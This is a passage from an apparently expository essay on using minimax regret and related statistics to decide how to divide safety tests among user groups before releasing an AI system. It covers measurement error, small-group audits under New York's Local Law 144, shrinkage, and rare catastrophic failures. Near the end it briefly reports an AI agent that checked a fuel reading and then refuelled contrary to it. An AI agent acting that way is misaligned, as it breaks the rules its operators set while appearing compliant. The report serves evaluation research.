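| 157 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.025 |

The simple rule gets worse as the number of tests rises beyond 157. If the measured effect is slightly negative, a developer with 10,000 tests will almost always withhold the system, even though the true effect could be nearly +0.05. With fewer tests, chance would sometimes lead the developer to release it, which limits the worst-case loss. The best possible rule hedges deliberately. With 1,000 tests, one such rule releases the system to everyone if the average test result is above about +0.05, to no one if it is below about −0.05, and to a gradually rising share of users in between (about 70% at +0.02).

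A developer who cannot release to part of a group could achieve the same maximum regret by picking 157 of the 1,000 results at random and ignoring the rest. The other 843 therefore have no value under minimax regret. They can still reduce regret in states other than the worst one, so a Bayesian developer might find them useful.

Trials with missing data have a similar limit. *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data* (Stoye, 2007) considers a trial that can recruit from only part of the target population, while the rest might respond differently. If anyone in the population cannot be recruited, maximum regret stops falling once the sample reaches some finite size. For outcomes between 0 and 1, it then stays at half the share of the population that cannot be recruited.

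Stoye's exact result agrees with the formula above. If 10% of the population is missing, those people could shift the average effect by up to 0.1 in either direction, so *k* = 0.1 and the floor is 0.05. The other 90% contribute a noise of 0.9 per participant. The formula gives (π/2)(0.9/0.1)², or about 127 participants, and so does Stoye's exact calculation. If half the population is missing, testing more than one participant does not reduce the maximum regret.

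Stoye also found that a planner can ignore a small amount of missing data if the sample is small enough. If the missing share is unknown, the planner should assume the largest share they consider possible. A planner who cannot rule out that almost everyone is missing does best to ignore the data. Similarly, a developer needs some credible limit on *k* before tests can reduce maximum regret.

### Capping tests and improving measurement

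The practical rule is to stop adding tests to a group once it has (π/2)(*s*/*k*)² of them, and to spend the remaining money on reducing *k*. This cap does not depend on the group's size. The earlier example had four groups, 10,000 tests and noise *s* of 1 in every group. If *k* is 0.05 in each group, the cap is 628 tests per group, or about 2,500 in total. The earlier allocation gave the largest group 6,561. Total maximum regret is now 0.025, about ten times the 0.00256 calculated without measurement error, and the other 7,500 tests would not reduce it.

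It often makes sense to stop testing before reaching the cap. In the table above, going from 50 to 157 tests reduces maximum regret only from 0.027 to 0.025.

Doubling *k* cuts the cap to a quarter, so the groups that simulators imitate worst should get the fewest simulated tests. Seshadri and colleagues found a gap of 11 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If simulated conversations might misstate a group's success rate by up to that much, and the noise is 0.5, the cap is only about 32 tests. A developer who trusted that study could instead subtract 11 points from the simulated success rate, and *k* would then only need to cover the uncertainty in that correction.

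Tests without measurement error can be worth much more than ordinary ones. With a noise of 0.5, about 12 tests without measurement error would reduce maximum regret to 0.025, the same level as 157 or more ordinary tests with *k* = 0.05. If ordinary tests cost $5 and those without measurement error cost $50, a developer with $5,000 could run 1,000 ordinary tests and still have a maximum regret of at least 0.025. The same money would buy 100 tests without measurement error, which would reduce maximum regret to about 0.0085.

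The easiest improvement may be to tell the grader about the user. A developer who simulates a user has to write a profile anyway, so giving it to the grader takes almost no extra work. For real conversations, the developer may not know enough about the user to do this.

Expert graders cost more, but they need to grade only a sample. Kawano and colleagues describe a method called prediction-powered inference, in which an AI model grades every conversation and people grade a random sample. Correcting the AI average by the average difference between the human and AI grades on that sample removes the AI grader's systematic error. Sampling error remains, but more human grades can reduce it.

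But the AI grades may add little. In the dataset of user ratings, an AI model graded all 68,371 responses for about six dollars. Combining its grades with a 10% sample of human ratings reduced the error of the group estimates by only about 3% compared with using the human ratings alone. The AI grades left out much of what users cared about. Users rated the responses they chose 28 points higher than the ones they rejected, but the AI grades differed by only 5 points.

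Better grading does not make simulated users more realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest running most comparisons with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Their participants came from one mostly English-speaking American population. To estimate *k* for a group, the developer would need participants from that group.

Experts can also help design the tests. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots on conversations with teenagers about mental health, clinicians wrote the cases, helped refine the safety criteria over 11 rounds of discussion, scored conversations and checked whether the simulated teenagers sounded realistic. Such checks are valuable but imperfect. *VERA-MH* points out that clinicians may be most familiar with therapy transcripts, where people talk less directly than they do to chatbots.

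Experts also disagree about how to grade chatbots' decisions. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of medical chatbots that decide how urgently patients in Kenya, South Africa and India need care. In Kenya, a chatbot sent a case of vaginal bleeding to a clinician for review instead of treating it as an emergency. The evaluation team considered this one urgency level too low, while the clinical lead called it a miss. The simulated users were based on real conversations and checked by local teams, but some failures still occurred in conversations with real patients, so the developers needed to keep monitoring the chatbots after release.

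### Comparing scores between groups

Accurate scores can still mislead a developer who compares groups. Suppose a system fails on 1% of easy questions and 5% of hard ones, whoever asks them. If 90% of one group's questions are easy, the system fails on 1.4% of that group's questions. If only half of another group's questions are easy, it fails on 3% of them overall. The second rate is higher only because the second group asks a larger share of hard questions, but a developer who sees only the overall rates might conclude that the system works worse for that group even on similar questions.

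In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that this problem is common in models that predict outcomes such as illness. Even the best possible predictions generally differ in accuracy across groups, because the groups contain different mixes of cases. Neither more data nor a perfectly representative sample would remove the difference.

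One proposal is a controlled comparison, which reweights the whole population to match the group's mix of cases and then compares failure rates. In the example, giving everyone the second group's mix of questions produces a failure rate of 3%, the same as the group's own, so the mix explains the whole difference. But the comparison cannot show whether the system does as well as it could. If the developer could easily have halved the failure rate on hard questions, the comparison would still find no difference.

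For a release decision, the uncontrolled failure rate is usually the relevant one. If break-even is 2% for both groups, release harms the second group on balance, even though its failures come from harder questions. The controlled comparison helps the developer decide what to fix, and here it suggests improving answers to hard questions for everyone, since nothing about the second group itself seems to cause the failures. Equal failure rates can be misleading too. If both groups had a 3% failure rate, release would harm a group whose break-even rate was 2% and help one whose break-even rate was 10%.

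Biased selection makes both kinds of comparison less reliable. If the tests contain too many hard questions but represent each type fairly, the developer can reweight the results to match the mix of questions in real use. If failed conversations are more likely to enter the sample, the measured failure rates for both easy and hard questions are wrong, and reweighting will not correct them. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that the developer then needs explicit assumptions about how conversations were selected.

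## Splitting groups and sharing results between them

The minimax-regret formula divides tests among whatever groups the developer lists, so the list affects the result. Each group gets tests in proportion to (α_g *s_g*)^(2/3). If the developer splits a group into *m* equal parts with the same noise, each part has 1/*m* of the users, and the parts together get *m* × *m*^(−2/3) = *m*^(1/3) times as many tests, relative to the other groups, as the original group did. Splitting a group into eight parts therefore doubles its tests relative to the other groups.

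The table shows what happens in the earlier four-group example, with 10,000 tests and equal noise, if the developer splits the largest group into eight.

| Group | Tests before the split | Tests after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of users | 6,561 | 7,923 (about 990 per part) |
| 14% | 2,053 | 1,239 |
| 5% | 1,033 | 624 |
| 1% | 353 | 213 |

The smallest group loses 40% of its tests, although nothing about its members or the system has changed. Merging groups can also leave it with fewer tests. If the developer merged the three smaller groups, they would get 2,841 tests between them instead of 3,439. Dividing the 2,841 tests in proportion to users would leave 142 for the 1% group.

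The split also raises total maximum regret from 0.0026 to 0.0055. This does not mean that users are worse off, because regret is now the loss compared with the best decision for each of the eight parts, which is a harder standard to meet than the best single decision for the whole 80%.

### When to split a group

Splitting a group is useful only if the two parts could receive different decisions. For that, the system must be able to tell their members apart, and release must be able to help one part while harming the other. For example, splitting office workers into accountants and lawyers would be pointless if both failure rates were sure to be well below break-even.

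Even when the decisions could differ, splitting a group helps only if the developer has enough tests. Suppose a group has two equal halves whose net effects differ by at most *d*. If the developer makes one decision for both, the worst case after unlimited testing is that release helps one half by *d*/2 and harms the other by *d*/2. Either decision then has a regret of *d*/4 per member. Separate decisions avoid this regret but give each half only half the tests, which raises the maximum regret due to sampling error from 0.17 to 0.24 standard errors of the whole group's average. Splitting therefore lowers maximum regret only if *d* exceeds about 0.96 of those standard errors.

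The 14% group has 2,053 tests and a standard error of 0.022, so splitting it is worthwhile if the halves could differ by more than 0.021. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 2, this threshold is about one percentage point in the failure rate. With only 100 tests, the halves would have to be able to differ by about five points for a split to be worthwhile. Manski found the same trade-off between finer and coarser treatment rules in 2004.

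A developer making one decision for a whole group can still test its members at different rates. If failures are much more serious for some members than for others, the developer can use Neyman allocation within the group and reweight the results, as for any joint decision. All this assumes that the developer knows where a group might divide, and searching for unknown groups is a different task.

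### Overlapping groups

A teenager in acute distress belongs to two groups, so if the developer enters both in the formula, it counts that teenager's regret twice. To avoid this, the developer can divide users into cells that do not overlap, then merge the cells that would always receive the same decision.

Suppose 10% of users are under 18, 2% are in acute distress, and 0.4% are both. With equal noise and 10,000 tests, the formula gives

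- 7,553 tests to adults who are not in distress
- 1,719 to teenagers who are not in distress
- 521 to adults in distress
- 207 to teenagers in distress.

If the developer would make the same decision for all teenagers, whatever the conversation, it should merge the two teenage cells. The merged cell gets 1,795 tests, but only 72 of them go to teenagers in distress if the developer samples teenagers in proportion to their numbers. A developer who could treat teenagers in distress differently would give them almost three times as many tests.

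The same test can contribute to several reports. The 207 conversations with teenagers in distress also provide information about teenagers in general. They make up 11% of the tests of teenagers but represent only 4% of teenage users, so the developer has to reweight them before reporting an average for all teenagers.

The number of cells grows quickly when groups are split by several characteristics. Three age bands, ten languages and four uses make 120 cells. If the cells were equally large, 10,000 tests would provide about 83 for each. Merging cells that share a decision usually shortens the list a great deal, because few developers would run 120 different versions of a system.

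### New York's 2% rule

New York City had to decide what to do about small groups when it regulated hiring software. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, sets the audit method. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share selected in each sex category, each race or ethnicity category, and each combination of the two. A category's impact ratio is its share divided by the highest share of any category.

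An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that this exception is in New York City's implementing rules, not in the statute. The rules took effect on July 5, 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. Mufson, Moss and Lamm explain in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (2023) that the threshold is consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection.

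*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) reports that auditors use the exception and justify it by saying that such categories are too small for meaningful statistics. It lists American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders among the people left out, and argues that excluding them undermines a law meant to protect them. The same group can be above the threshold in one place and below it in another. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) notes that American Indians and Alaska Natives are about 3% of the US population but about 22% of Alaska's.

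The auditors have a point that impact ratios for small categories are imprecise. In a worked example in the rule, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.79, the lowest of 14 combined categories. If the tool had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90, the fourth highest. DCWP nevertheless includes this category in the example, along with two other combined categories below 2%.

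The exception also hides less information than its critics suggest. When auditors exclude a category, they must explain why and still publish its number of applicants and selection rate. A reader can then calculate the missing impact ratio by dividing one published rate by another. But this safeguard depends on enforcement, which the New York State Comptroller called "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

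A developer choosing tests before a release can create more test cases for a small category, whereas an auditor usually works with records of people who have already applied and cannot produce more applicants. The New York rule allows for this by letting an employer use test data when there are too few historical records for a statistically significant audit. The employer must then explain how it obtained the data, but the rule sets no minimum for small categories.

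Minimax regret gives every group some tests, however small the group is. If a group makes up 0.1% of users and everyone else forms a second group with equal noise, the small group gets 99 of 10,000 tests, about ten times its proportional share. Leaving a small group untested can raise even the total regret. In the four-group example, suppose the effect on the 1% group could be anywhere within ±0.5. If the developer released or withheld the system for that group without testing it, the maximum regret would be 0.5 per member, which adds 0.005 to the total. Giving the group's 353 tests to the other groups would reduce their combined regret to 0.0024, but the total would be 0.0074, nearly three times the 0.0026 under the minimax-regret allocation.

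### Small samples and statistical power

Almost every subgroup is too small to test by the usual standard of statistical power. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) presents a fairness audit for models that predict medical risks, tried on synthetic patients with 16 conditions. The audit compared error rates across 15 characteristics, such as income, race and insurance, and across three combinations of characteristics. In simulations, it needed between 8,000 and 12,000 patients per group to reach the conventional 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap in error rates. The chance was 73% with 8,000 patients per group and 88% with 12,000.

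None of the 78 subgroups in Roy and colleagues' audit had as many as 8,000 patients. The median subgroup had 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. The three combinations of characteristics showed the largest gaps, but Roy and colleagues left them out of their significance tests because they had not set a minimum subgroup size in advance. The gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of the 16 conditions. However, the audit could reliably detect only gaps of at least 33 points, so this result was not evidence that the model treated age groups equally. Because the patients were synthetic, these findings concern the audit method and not real medical models.

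Even so, samples this small can be useful for a release decision, which does not require statistical significance. If the noise is 1, testing a group 308 times limits its maximum regret to about 0.01, and testing it 30 times limits it to about 0.03, far below the 0.5 in the example of an untested group. An audit that reports only significant differences would probably report nothing about a group with 30 tests, even though those tests can prevent most of the possible loss.

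The argument does not hold when failures are rare and serious. A group that makes up 0.01% of users would get about 20 of the 10,000 tests if its noise were the same as everyone else's. As an earlier example showed, 20 tests still leave a maximum regret of 0.59 when *B* = 1 and *L* = 50. The developer could pay for more tests, restrict the system for that group, or rely on results from a similar group. *Identities are not Interchangeable* suggests adding qualitative data for groups too small for statistics. For example, long interviews with a few members might reveal a kind of failure that the tests don't cover.

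### When tests cost different amounts

Testing some groups costs more because the developer has to hire clinicians or find graders who speak an uncommon language. With a fixed budget, the last dollar spent on each group should lower total maximum regret by the same amount. If a test in group *g* costs *c_g*, this gives

*n_g* proportional to (α_g *s_g*/*c_g*)^(2/3).

If each test for a group costs five times as much, the group gets about a third as many tests before rescaling, but the developer still spends 1.7 times as much on it.

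Suppose a developer has $50,000, enough for the 10,000 tests in the four-group example at $5 each. If tests of the smallest group cost $25 each, the formula allocates that group 118 tests instead of 353, but spending on it rises from about $1,770 to $2,950. Its maximum regret per member increases from 0.009 to 0.016.

This may seem unfair to a group that differs from the others only in being expensive to test. Under the criterion that protects the group with the highest regret, costs do not affect the division. With equal noise, every group gets the same number of tests, and in the example the higher price reduces that number from 2,500 to 1,250 for all four groups. For a joint decision with reweighted results, however, *n_g* should be proportional to α_g *s_g*/√*c_g*, so a fivefold increase in cost cuts a group's tests to 45% of their original number before rescaling.

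### Using one group's results for another

A developer who cannot test a group may be able to use results from a similar one, given a bound on how much the two groups' net effects could differ. Suppose the noise is 1 and the difference is at most 0.04. Even if the developer knew the tested group's effect exactly, the untested group's maximum regret would be half the bound, or 0.02, by the same reasoning as for tests that mismeasure real use. The developer could get the same maximum regret from 73 tests of that group itself.

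Reaching 0.02 by borrowing takes many more tests than that, because the tested group's results also contain sampling error.

| Tests of the similar group | Maximum regret for the untested group | Tests of its own that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 38 |
| 200 | 0.024 | 53 |
| 500 | 0.021 | 69 |
| 982 or more | 0.020 | 73 |

Borrowing is therefore a poor substitute for testing a group directly, but it can be nearly free when the developer has to test the similar group anyway. At $25 a test, 73 direct tests would cost $1,825. In the four-group example, the smallest group already gets 353 tests and has a maximum regret of 0.009. Relying solely on another group's results would lower that regret only if the two groups' effects were sure to be within 0.018 of each other.

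Combining the two groups' results can do better than using either alone. Suppose the developer runs 73 tests of the small group and 1,000 of the similar one, and the effects differ by at most 0.04. Weighting the small group's average at 40% and the similar group's at 60% reduces maximum regret from 0.020 to about 0.015. The small group would need about 124 tests to achieve that without the other group's results.

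### Choosing which groups to test

If the developer can test only a few groups, it has to choose the ones whose results will be most useful for the rest. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for policy experiments. A policymaker can run an experiment in at most *k* places and will use the results to decide whether to adopt the policy in others. For every pair of places, the policymaker knows a bound on how much the policy's effects could differ between them. The bounds must be consistent with each other, so two places that are each close to a third cannot be very far apart.

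In the *k*-median problem from operations research, a planner chooses where to open *k* facilities, such as warehouses, to minimize the total distance between customers and their nearest facility. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that the policymaker's choice has the same form. Places for experiments correspond to warehouses, places awaiting a decision correspond to customers, and the bounds correspond to distances. If every bound is more than about 1.25 times the largest relevant standard error, the lowest possible maximum regret is half the average bound between each place and the nearest one tested.

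A developer could use the result to choose which language to hire graders for. Suppose the system is due for release in three languages and the developer can hire graders for only one of two others. The table gives invented bounds on the differences in net effect.

| Tested language | First release language | Second release language | Third release language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
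| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

If the three release languages have equal numbers of users, the developer should test in A, which gives an average maximum regret of 0.28/6, or about 0.047, against 0.050 for B. If the third language has half the users and the others have a quarter each, the weighted average bound is 0.12 for A and 0.10 for B, so B is the better choice. Because the smallest bound is 0.04, the result holds only if the developer runs more than 982 tests in the chosen language when the noise is 1.

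When the developer tests in several languages, the best rule under these conditions bases each decision only on the nearest tested language. Averaging over several languages would reduce sampling error, but it would also bring in languages that could differ more from the one in question. When the bounds are large, that possible bias matters more than the sampling error. If all the bounds were zero, the developer should combine all results and give more weight to the more precise ones. For bounds between these extremes, Montiel Olea and colleagues have no exact solution for the choice of places.

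The computation is easy for problems of realistic size. In an application with 41 places, finding the best set of up to ten took seconds on a laptop. To make that choice, the policymaker only needs to know the relative size of the bounds, not their absolute size. A developer who thought that differences between languages were proportional to some measure of distance could therefore choose which languages to test without knowing the constant of proportionality, but would need it to calculate the maximum regret.

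The bounds are the weakest part of the method when applied to AI systems. Speakers of two closely related languages may use a chatbot for very different things. Failure rates from earlier releases would be better evidence, if the developer measured them equally well in each language.

Testing a model in a language still leaves some doubt about releasing it in that language. A policy's effect can change between an experiment and full adoption, which the economist John List calls the voltage effect. Montiel Olea and colleagues allow for this by treating a place before and after adoption as two places and bounding the difference between them. For an AI developer, the bound would apply to the difference between tests and real use.

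### Small area estimation

Bounds describe the worst case. Small area estimation, another way to share results between groups, uses the data to estimate how much groups typically differ. Survey statisticians developed it for surveys with a large total sample but few respondents in some areas, and Kawano and colleagues apply it to AI evaluation.

The standard version is the Fay–Herriot model of 1979. The statistician first calculates each group's average from its own tests. A regression across all the groups then predicts each group's average from known characteristics, such as the average grade that an AI grader gave. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two. The weight on the group's own result is

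σ²/(σ² + *s_g*²/*n_g*),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true group averages around the predictions. If σ = 0.05 and *s* = 1, a group with 100 tests gets a weight of 20% on its own result, one with 353 tests gets 47% and one with 6,561 tests gets 94%. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls imprecise results toward the prediction.

Kawano and colleagues combine this model with prediction-powered inference, which uses a sample of reliable grades to correct automatic ones. Their method, prediction-powered smoothing, first uses the automatic grades to make each group's own estimate more precise, relying on them less if they predict the reliable grades poorly. It then shrinks the improved estimates toward the regression. An extended version also uses a hierarchy of groups, so that groups in the same category influence each other's estimates most.

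They tested the method on data where they knew every answer, so they could calculate the true averages. The first dataset had 9,324 benchmark questions in 34 task types. They sampled 10% of the questions, about 27 per type, and estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on each type. Estimates from each type's own results alone had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. When the extra information was how often earlier models had answered each question correctly, prediction-powered smoothing reduced this error to 6.1 points, and the hierarchical version reduced it to 5.9. Reaching 5.9 points without smoothing would take roughly 1.8 times as many questions.

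Most of the improvement came from the extra information. Shrinking the estimates for every task type toward a common average, without information to distinguish the types, barely helped. The quality of the information was also hard to judge from individual questions. Two earlier models' answers predicted whether phi-4 would answer a question correctly about equally well, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33, but one model's answers were much more useful than the other's for predicting phi-4's average on each task type.

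The second dataset was the collection of user ratings described earlier. Kawano and colleagues divided the responses into 63 groups, one for each combination of 21 language models and three types of conversation, and again sampled 10%. Ratings run from 1 to 100, and the table shows the typical error in the average rating.

| Method | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Each group's own ratings only | 2.5 |
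| Ratings corrected with AI grades | 2.4 |
| Smoothing with AI grades | 2.3 |
| Smoothing with AI grades and a hierarchy | 1.9 |
| Smoothing with AI grades and features of the conversation | 1.5 |

The AI grades correlated at only 0.40 with individual ratings but at 0.93 with group averages, which explains how a grader that adds little to a single group's estimate can still help to compare groups. In the quarter of groups with the least precise results, the best method cut the average width of the 95% confidence intervals from 15 points to 7. These groups also had the lowest satisfaction, so a developer would probably want the extra precision most for them.

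Adding the hierarchy to the best method raised its error from 1.5 to 1.7 points, so a developer cannot assume that a more elaborate model is better. Kawano and colleagues provide a way to compare methods using only the sample. Their procedure leaves out part of the sample, predicts the group averages from the rest, and corrects for the sampling error in the part left out. In the sample they examined in detail, it ranked seven methods in the same order as their true errors.

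These groups were combinations of models and conversation types, not groups of people. The errors for user ratings were also weighted by the number of responses in each group, so a method could score well overall while being badly wrong about a small group.

### How shrinkage can hide an unusual group

Shrinkage works well on average because most groups resemble the prediction. It can fail badly for one that does not. Suppose the other groups suggest that release will benefit a group by 0.10 per member, but its true effect is a harm of 0.10. As before, σ = 0.05 and the noise is 1. With 353 tests, the group's own average would typically be about −0.10, but the weighted average would be

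0.47 × (−0.10) + 0.53 × 0.10 = +0.006.

The developer would release a system that harms the group. With random variation in the test results, the probability of this mistake is 60%, compared with 3% if the developer used only the group's own results. The group would need more than 400 tests of its own for the weighted average to be more likely than not to have the right sign.

Kawano and colleagues warn that a poor regression does the most damage in small groups, because their estimates rely on it most. Unusual needs are also easiest to miss in small groups. If a translation error makes a system give dangerous medical advice in one language, shrinkage would still use good results from 30 other languages to improve that language's score, even though those results provide no evidence about the error.

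One safeguard is to compare each group's own average with its prediction before combining them. In the example, the two differ by 0.20. If the model were right, this difference would have a standard deviation of 0.073, from both sampling error and ordinary variation between groups, and a gap this large would occur in fewer than 1% of groups. The developer should then set aside the prediction for that group and test the group more. With many groups, some ordinary ones will also stand out by chance, so this safeguard will lead to some unnecessary tests.

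The check works only if each group has enough tests of its own. In the example, it takes about 133 tests before the typical gap is two standard deviations wide. This conflicts with the main reason to share results, which is to reduce the number of tests small groups need. A smoothing model can produce an estimate for a group with no tests, but that estimate is only a prediction, and the group has no results that could show it is different.

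## Severe harms that are too rare for the standard formula

Some failures are so harmful that release breaks even only if they are extremely rare. The tests will then probably contain no failures, so the formula for a group's maximum regret, 0.17 × *s_g*/√*n_g*, can be badly wrong, as it was for the group with 20 tests. The two-thirds rule for dividing tests is based on the same formula, so it can fail too.

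Suppose a good conversation is worth *B* = 1 and a failure does harm *L* = 10,000. Release breaks even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and the noise is 100. Never releasing has a maximum regret of 1 (*L*/10,000), as before. For 1,000 tests, the formula gives a maximum regret of 0.54, a little over half as much. But exact binomial probabilities give a maximum regret of 3.3 for a developer who releases after 1,000 clean tests. If the true failure rate is 11 in 10,000, release loses an average of 10 per conversation, and all 1,000 tests are clean a third of the time. The developer would have a lower maximum regret if they skipped the tests and withheld the system.

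The exact figures here and below are direct calculations from the break-even model, not published results. After *n* clean tests, the largest expected regret from a harmful release is approximately

(*L*/*n*) × e^(−(*np\** + 1)).

Setting this equal to *B* gives *np\** ≈ 0.28, so tests can improve on never releasing only if the group gets at least about 0.28/*p\** tests. When the break-even rate *p\** is 2%, the minimum is about 14, so the 20 tests for people in acute distress in the earlier example were just enough to be useful. The minimum rises to about 2,800 when *p\** is 1 in 10,000, and to about 280,000 when it is one in a million.

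Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, found that the best rule for small samples can differ considerably from following the sample average. For rare failures, even 1,000 tests are a small sample, because a system at the break-even failure rate would fail only 0.1 times on average.

### Releasing to a fraction after clean tests

A developer who can release to a random fraction of users does not face this sharp minimum. The table shows the maximum regret of each approach when *p\** is 1 in 10,000.

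| Tests | Standard formula | Release to everyone after zero failures | Best partial release | Share released after zero failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.70 | 36 | 0.97 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 3.3 | 0.77 | 23% |
| 2,800 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 100% |

With partial release, even 100 tests reduce the maximum regret slightly. With 10,000 tests, the best rule also releases to about 15% of users after exactly one failure. The standard formula is close to the exact result at that point, so it is reasonable to use once *np\** is at least 1.

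The developer could instead randomize, with a 23% chance of releasing to everyone. The expected regret would be the same, but a harmful system might reach every user. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) proposes minimizing the average of squared regret, which gives large losses extra weight and favours treating only a fraction of the population. Under that criterion, the developer would release to only about an eighth of users after 1,000 clean tests.

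### Testing some groups fully and others not at all

Suppose ten equally large groups all have a break-even rate of 1 in 10,000, and the developer has 20,000 tests. The table shows the sum of the ten groups' maximum regrets if the developer withholds the system from any group it does not test.

| Division of tests | All-or-nothing release within each group | Partial release allowed |
|---|---|---|
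| 2,000 for each of ten groups | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 5,000 for each of four groups | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| 10,000 for each of two groups | 8.4 | 8.4 |

If partial release is impossible, dividing the tests equally does not reduce regret, since 2,000 tests are too few for any group. Testing four groups and withholding the system from the other six is better, because the reduction in regret per test is greatest at about 0.55/*p\** tests, or 5,500 per group here. If partial release is possible, the equal division is the best of the three because the first tests of each group then reduce regret the most.

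Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, found a similar pattern in experiments at Netflix. They studied how a company should divide a pool of users among experiments on new ideas, using a Bayesian prior taken from past experiments. When most ideas are unlikely to help, a very small experiment rarely changes the decision, so the value of each additional user rises at first and then falls. The best plan splits the users equally among some of the ideas and leaves the rest untested. If the pool is small enough, all the users go to one experiment.

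The standard formula can waste tests when only one group faces severe failures. In the four-group example, suppose *L* rises to 10,000 for the group with 1% of users, while the other groups keep a noise of 1. With 2,000 tests, the formula gives this group 882, far below the 2,800 it needs. If the developer has to release to the whole group or no one in it, those tests are useless, and giving them to the other groups lowers total maximum regret from 0.0173 to 0.0154. With 10,000 tests, the formula gives the group 4,411, which is more than 2,800 but still too few. The best number is about 6,800, which lowers the total from 0.0086 to 0.0070.

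When several groups have rare, severe failures, the developer should usually start by testing those with the largest α_g*B_g*²/*L_g*. A tenfold increase in a group's *L* makes each test of that group a tenth as valuable, because the developer needs ten times as many tests to reach a useful result. The standard formula, by contrast, always assigns a group more tests when its failures are more severe. Untested groups avoid the harm but also lose the benefit, unless the developer can offer them a restricted version with a lower *L*.

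A developer who wants to minimize the highest regret of any group gains nothing from testing only some groups, because each untested group still has a regret of 1. The developer needs either a partial release or enough tests for every group.

### When only a joint decision is possible

If the developer must release to everyone or no one, results from different groups can count toward the same decision. In the example with ten groups, the 20,000 tests would reduce the maximum regret of a joint decision to about 0.14 per conversation, even though 2,000 tests were too few for any group on its own. This figure excludes what users lose because the developer cannot treat groups differently.

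As in an earlier example, release can be the right joint decision even if it seriously harms a small group. The benefit to other users also reduces the number of tests the small group needs. Suppose only 1% of users face failures that each do 10,000 units of harm, and everyone else safely gains 1 unit per conversation. If the small group's failure rate is *p*, the average net effect is 1 − 100*p*. Releasing to everyone breaks even when 1% of the small group's conversations fail, which is a hundred times the group's own break-even rate. Testing that group just 28 times can be enough to do better than never releasing.

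If each failure did a million units of harm, the joint decision would break even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in the small group. The developer would need about 2,800 tests of that group before it could justify releasing the system to anyone. Those tests would be valuable even though they concern only 1% of users, because everyone else's benefit depends on the results.

### The rule of three

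Safety evaluations often aim for a statistical guarantee instead of low regret. If *n* independent tests contain no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This approximation, called the rule of three, comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 tests with no failures, nearly eleven times the minimum for a useful release decision.

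Insisting on zero failures can lead the developer to withhold a good system. If the true failure rate is 0.36 in 10,000, release brings a net benefit of 0.64 per conversation, but 30,000 tests will contain at least one failure 66% of the time. Requiring zero failures in 30,000 tests has a maximum regret of 0.42, about twice the 0.20 from requiring zero failures in 10,000. If the developer releases after at most two failures in 30,000 tests, maximum regret falls to 0.11. The zero-failure rule for 30,000 tests makes more sense for a developer who considers a loss from wrongful release about 70 times as bad as an equal loss from wrongful withholding.

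Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change beliefs about the failure rate. Suppose the rate is either 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean tests, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If the possible rates are instead 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, the same result reduces the odds by less than 3%. Kaur compares eight evaluation suites with this standard and finds them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

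More revealing tests need less repetition. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a procedure produces a harmful answer 90% of the time from an unsafe system and 10% of the time from a safe one. One attempt that produces no harmful answer is as informative as about 4,400 clean results from a standard benchmark with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the procedure succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of system, its result does not help the developer tell which kind it has. The developer also needs to know how often users would encounter such answers, which an attack designed to provoke them does not measure.

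Repeated runs of the same test can make the rule of three too optimistic. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) examines 456 runs of AI agents on 114 tasks. One of the rules had no violations, so the upper bound on its violation rate would be 0.66% if all the runs were independent. Treating only the tasks as independent raises the bound to 2.6%. The bound also covers only violations of the rule as written. Another rule required agents to check fuel usage before refuelling. They always did, but in one run an agent then refuelled contrary to the reading.

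### Losses with no credible limit

The minimum number of tests grows in proportion to the largest possible loss, *L*, so no number is enough if *L* is unbounded. With *B* = 1, a developer with 10,000 clean tests can justify release to a whole group only if *L* is less than about 36,000. If *L* is a million, releasing to the whole group has a maximum regret of 36, and the best partial release reaches only 3% of users. That share approaches zero as *L* increases. With no bound on *L*, the developer withholds the system whatever the tests show, much as under maximin.

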